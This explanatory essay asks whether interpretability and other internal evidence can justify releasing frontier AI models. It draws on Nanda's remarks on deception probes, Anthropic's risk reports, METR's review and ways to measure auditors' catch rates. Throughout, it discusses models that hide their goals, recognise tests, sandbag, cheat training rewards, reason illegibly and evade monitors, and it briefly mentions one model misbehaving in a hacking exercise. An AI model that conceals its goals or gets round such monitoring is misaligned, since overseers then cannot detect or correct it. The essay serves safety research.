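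Commenters on the essay suggested ways round the problem of proving a negative, including running only the part of the model that people understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any hidden mechanism for deception, and nobody would have to show that the discarded part was harmless. But another commenter replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they described. Nanda added that many rules that each make sense might still combine into something nobody expected. Goodfire's later experiment switched off most of a model's neurons with little loss, but it kept the strongest neurons, which aren't necessarily the ones that people understand.

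The other suggestion was to measure only whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. On this view, the trend is enough because a nearly aligned model will either help make its successors better aligned or secretly preserve its own goals. The trend is much easier to measure, but the result still depends on the catch rate. Suppose a probe detects deception in 2% of one model's transcripts and 1% of its successor's. If the probe's catch rate fell from 80% to 40% between the two models, the actual rate of deception stayed at 2.5%.

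The catch rate could easily change that much. When a commenter mentioned deception probes that were 95–99% accurate, Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models. He thought 99.9% would be impressive even in a well-studied setting.

Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence, each with different weaknesses, so that even an inaccurate method can add some protection. He also proposed steering a model's belief about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

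### Whether Nanda has changed his mind

Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that developers need a portfolio of methods. In a passage of the interview reproduced in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model isn't being deceptive, and he didn't think anything else could either. He warned listeners not to take this as a reason to cut investment in the field. His team's change of direction in December 2025 and his unenthusiastic response to Goodfire's neuron work in 2026 are consistent with these statements.

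He is more hopeful about systems that come before superintelligence. If developers get the early stages right, he told 80,000 Hours, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them. That level of confidence may be enough for many releases, particularly when other safeguards limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

In the essay, Nanda ranked interpretability below reading a model's chain of thought, which he considered an easier way to make progress. He reasoned that a model working at the limit of its ability would need to write down its intermediate steps. A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, doubted that this would hold for the models that matter most, because they might reason in a form that people can't read. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI have moved toward this kind of reasoning. That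 weakens the alternative Nanda preferred, though it doesn't make interpretability any more reliable.

### Predicting what a model will do next

*The limited upside of interpretability* raises an older objection that goes further than Nanda's. It argues that an advanced AI's behaviour in a complicated environment will probably be "computationally irreducible", meaning that no shortcut predicts it better than running the system in that environment. If so, studying a model's internals before release can't replace watching what it does afterwards, however good the tools become.

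Interpretability is unlikely to show exactly what a model will do after release, partly because the model may then have thoughts that it never had during testing and that no inspection could have found beforehand. But a release decision doesn't require exact predictions. Most people can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but they can predict that it will beat them because they know its goal is to win. A developer that knew its model's goals could likewise make useful predictions without foreseeing each step.

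*The limited upside of interpretability* accepts that coarse-grained models of a system could make robust but limited predictions. But current tools are better at finding the topics an AI model is processing than at finding its aims.

### The part that internal evidence plays in risk reports

Developers already have to justify their release decisions, and Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview. The model could cause harm only if it attempted something harmful and the attempt succeeded despite the company's monitoring and security, so Anthropic estimates the two risks separately. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

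Interpretability plays a small part in this argument. Anthropic relies more on its experience with earlier models, reasoning that if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared in use. It then says it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of white-box investigation it has done on recent models. In the contents of an earlier report on sabotage, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability investigations among its reasons for thinking the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. Other reasons included tests of the model's ability to carry out sabotage and its limited reliability on complex tasks.

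Interpretability isn't the only check whose miss rate is unknown. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the training environments for ways to earn rewards by cheating. The review found many problems, but Anthropic wrote that it had "not quantified" the review's effectiveness and knew that some bad environments had got through. The company did test how often a later check, its monitoring of reinforcement learning, caught problems it already knew about. It would be unfair to exclude interpretability for a fault shared by evidence that developers already use.

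In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave four reasons for its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

| Source of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
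| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong case, but only if they are unlikely to all mislead together. Suppose each of the four reasons would be misleading 30% of the time. If they mislead independently, all four do so in fewer than 1% of cases. If a single hidden fact could make them all mislead at once, the figure could be close to 30%.

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If the models are better at concealment than Anthropic thinks, the problem would extend beyond testing, because a model that could hide its goals from testers could probably also hide them during training and in everyday use. Anthropic lists as limitations that this claim may be wrong and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

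No section heading in the misalignment argument mentions interpretability, though Anthropic uses it within the alignment assessment. It is one contributor to one of four reasons for one of eight claims. A reader who discounted the interpretability results entirely would probably reach a similar conclusion.

### METR's review of the August report

METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

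Releasing a more capable model can require stronger evidence that it is aligned. Suppose there is a 4.5% chance that a model is misaligned, and a 2% chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.09%. If the next model would be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk rises to 0.9%, even though the evidence about its alignment is just as good. To bring the risk back to 0.09%, the developer would need evidence that lowered the estimated chance of misalignment to 0.45%. A more capable model may also be better at hiding misalignment, so the old tests could become less likely to detect it when the developer needs more reliable tests.

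METR's October 2026 review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR did not have the kind of access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. It had received drafts and other material for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic could have vetoed the 2026 review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR says it changed some wording after feedback but none of its conclusions.

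The internal version made METR more worried about Anthropic's monitoring. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in one of the safeguards meant to make up for uncertainty about alignment.

### What companies and laws require

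Other companies' evidence is harder to judge. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to models' raw chains of thought and non-public information. Asking for chains of thought was sensible at the time, but an assessment that depends on them will become less informative if models write down less of their reasoning.

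No agreed standard exists for any of this evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks the companies' claims are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

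Laws have not settled what evidence should justify a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them choose their evidence, so a company can comply without examining a model's activations. A rule that required white-box evidence today could require little more than that somebody examine the model, because nobody has established how often such examinations catch problems, and the results are not informative without that rate.

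A company's own rules matter too, since evidence can justify a release only if different evidence could have stopped it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Nathan Calvin's criticisms, one of which is that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is this unsettled, but it also means Anthropic has no obligation to act on an inconclusive interpretability result.

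### The optimists' strongest reply

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks". That would require using interpretability to rule problems out, and no current evidence shows that it can. Optimists would have a stronger case if they made a more modest claim.

Developers will decide whether to release models even when they lack good evidence. Regulators approve medicines after trials that can miss rare side effects, and often before anyone fully understands how the medicines work. Interpretability's inability to provide certainty is not an objection to using it if developers would otherwise decide with even less information.

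The other sources of evidence are also getting worse. Models recognise tests more often and write down less of their reasoning. Training may also have made what they do write less trustworthy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, evaluators cannot tell them apart from the answers alone.

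Finally, internal evidence may fail in different ways from other evidence. Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4 offers some support for this, because it and a text classifier tended to make different errors. A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that activations may be a more faithful record than outputs, especially in commercial models, because companies put much more effort into making outputs sound friendly than into how activations look.

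The earlier calculation shows how much an internal test could help. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of misaligned models today but only 20% of future ones. Suppose also that an internal test catches 30% of the misaligned models that pass them, and that both kinds of test wrongly flag 5% of safe models.

| Evidence, if nothing raises an alarm | Behavioural tests catch 60% | Behavioural tests catch 20% |
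|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests only | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Behavioural and internal tests | 3.3% | 6.4% |

The optimists are right that internal evidence becomes more valuable as behavioural tests weaken. It lowers the probability by 1.1 percentage points in the first case and 2.1 in the second. But the developer is still less sure than before the behavioural tests weakened, because the probability is now 6.4% with both kinds of test, and it was 4.5% then with behavioural tests alone. The added value of internal evidence can therefore be a good reason to invest in interpretability even as the case for releasing the model gets weaker.

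The reply also depends on the 30% figure, which is invented. If the internal test catches only models that the behavioural tests would have caught, it adds nothing. Natural language autoencoders missed some suspicions that were explicit in Opus 4.6's output, so nobody can assume that each kind of test catches what the other misses.

### Measuring the catch rate

The most important thing to measure is how often an internal test catches misaligned models that behave well in ordinary tests. A high overall catch rate is not enough, because it might come entirely from models that ordinary tests would also catch.

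Researchers could estimate the catch rate by planting flaws in many models, discarding any that the behavioural tests expose, and giving the rest to auditors together with clean models. The auditors shouldn't know which models have flaws, or how many do. To be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 90%, they would have to find the flaw in 29 flawed models out of 29. Bringing the risk down to 0.1% requires a catch rate of 99.1%, and showing that would take about 350 flawed models with no misses, whereas the sandbagging game used ten models.

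Planting hundreds of flaws and auditing for them would be expensive but possible if researchers made the flaws by briefly retraining existing models and AI agents did much of the auditing. The harder problem is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. They should at least be made by several teams using different methods, and some should be in models trained to resist the auditors' tools.

Developers can also learn from real failures, such as Claude Mythos 5's in the UK AISI's hacking exercise. Auditors who knew nothing about the incident could examine that model and some better-behaved ones, using only the evidence available before release, and predict which would misbehave. One correct answer would prove little, but correct answers on further incidents would make the method more credible. Auditors who haven't read about a famous case would be hard to find, so AI agents trained before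 it happened might be the best candidates.

The measurements also have to carry over to new models. Researchers could set a method and its thresholds on one generation, then measure its catch rate on the next without adjusting anything. If the rate dropped from 80% to 40%, developers could expect a similar drop next time and allow for it. They would need to publish failures as well as successes, as Cotra recommends, so that outsiders could check whether the quoted rate came from a favourable selection of tests.

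Before the audit begins, the company should also say what it will do with each result. If the prior probability of misalignment is 10%, and the test has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm raises that probability to 57%. If the company would still release the model after an alarm, the test would not affect its decision. If it would delay the release, it should expect to delay about one safe model in twenty, and it has to decide in advance whether to accept those delays.
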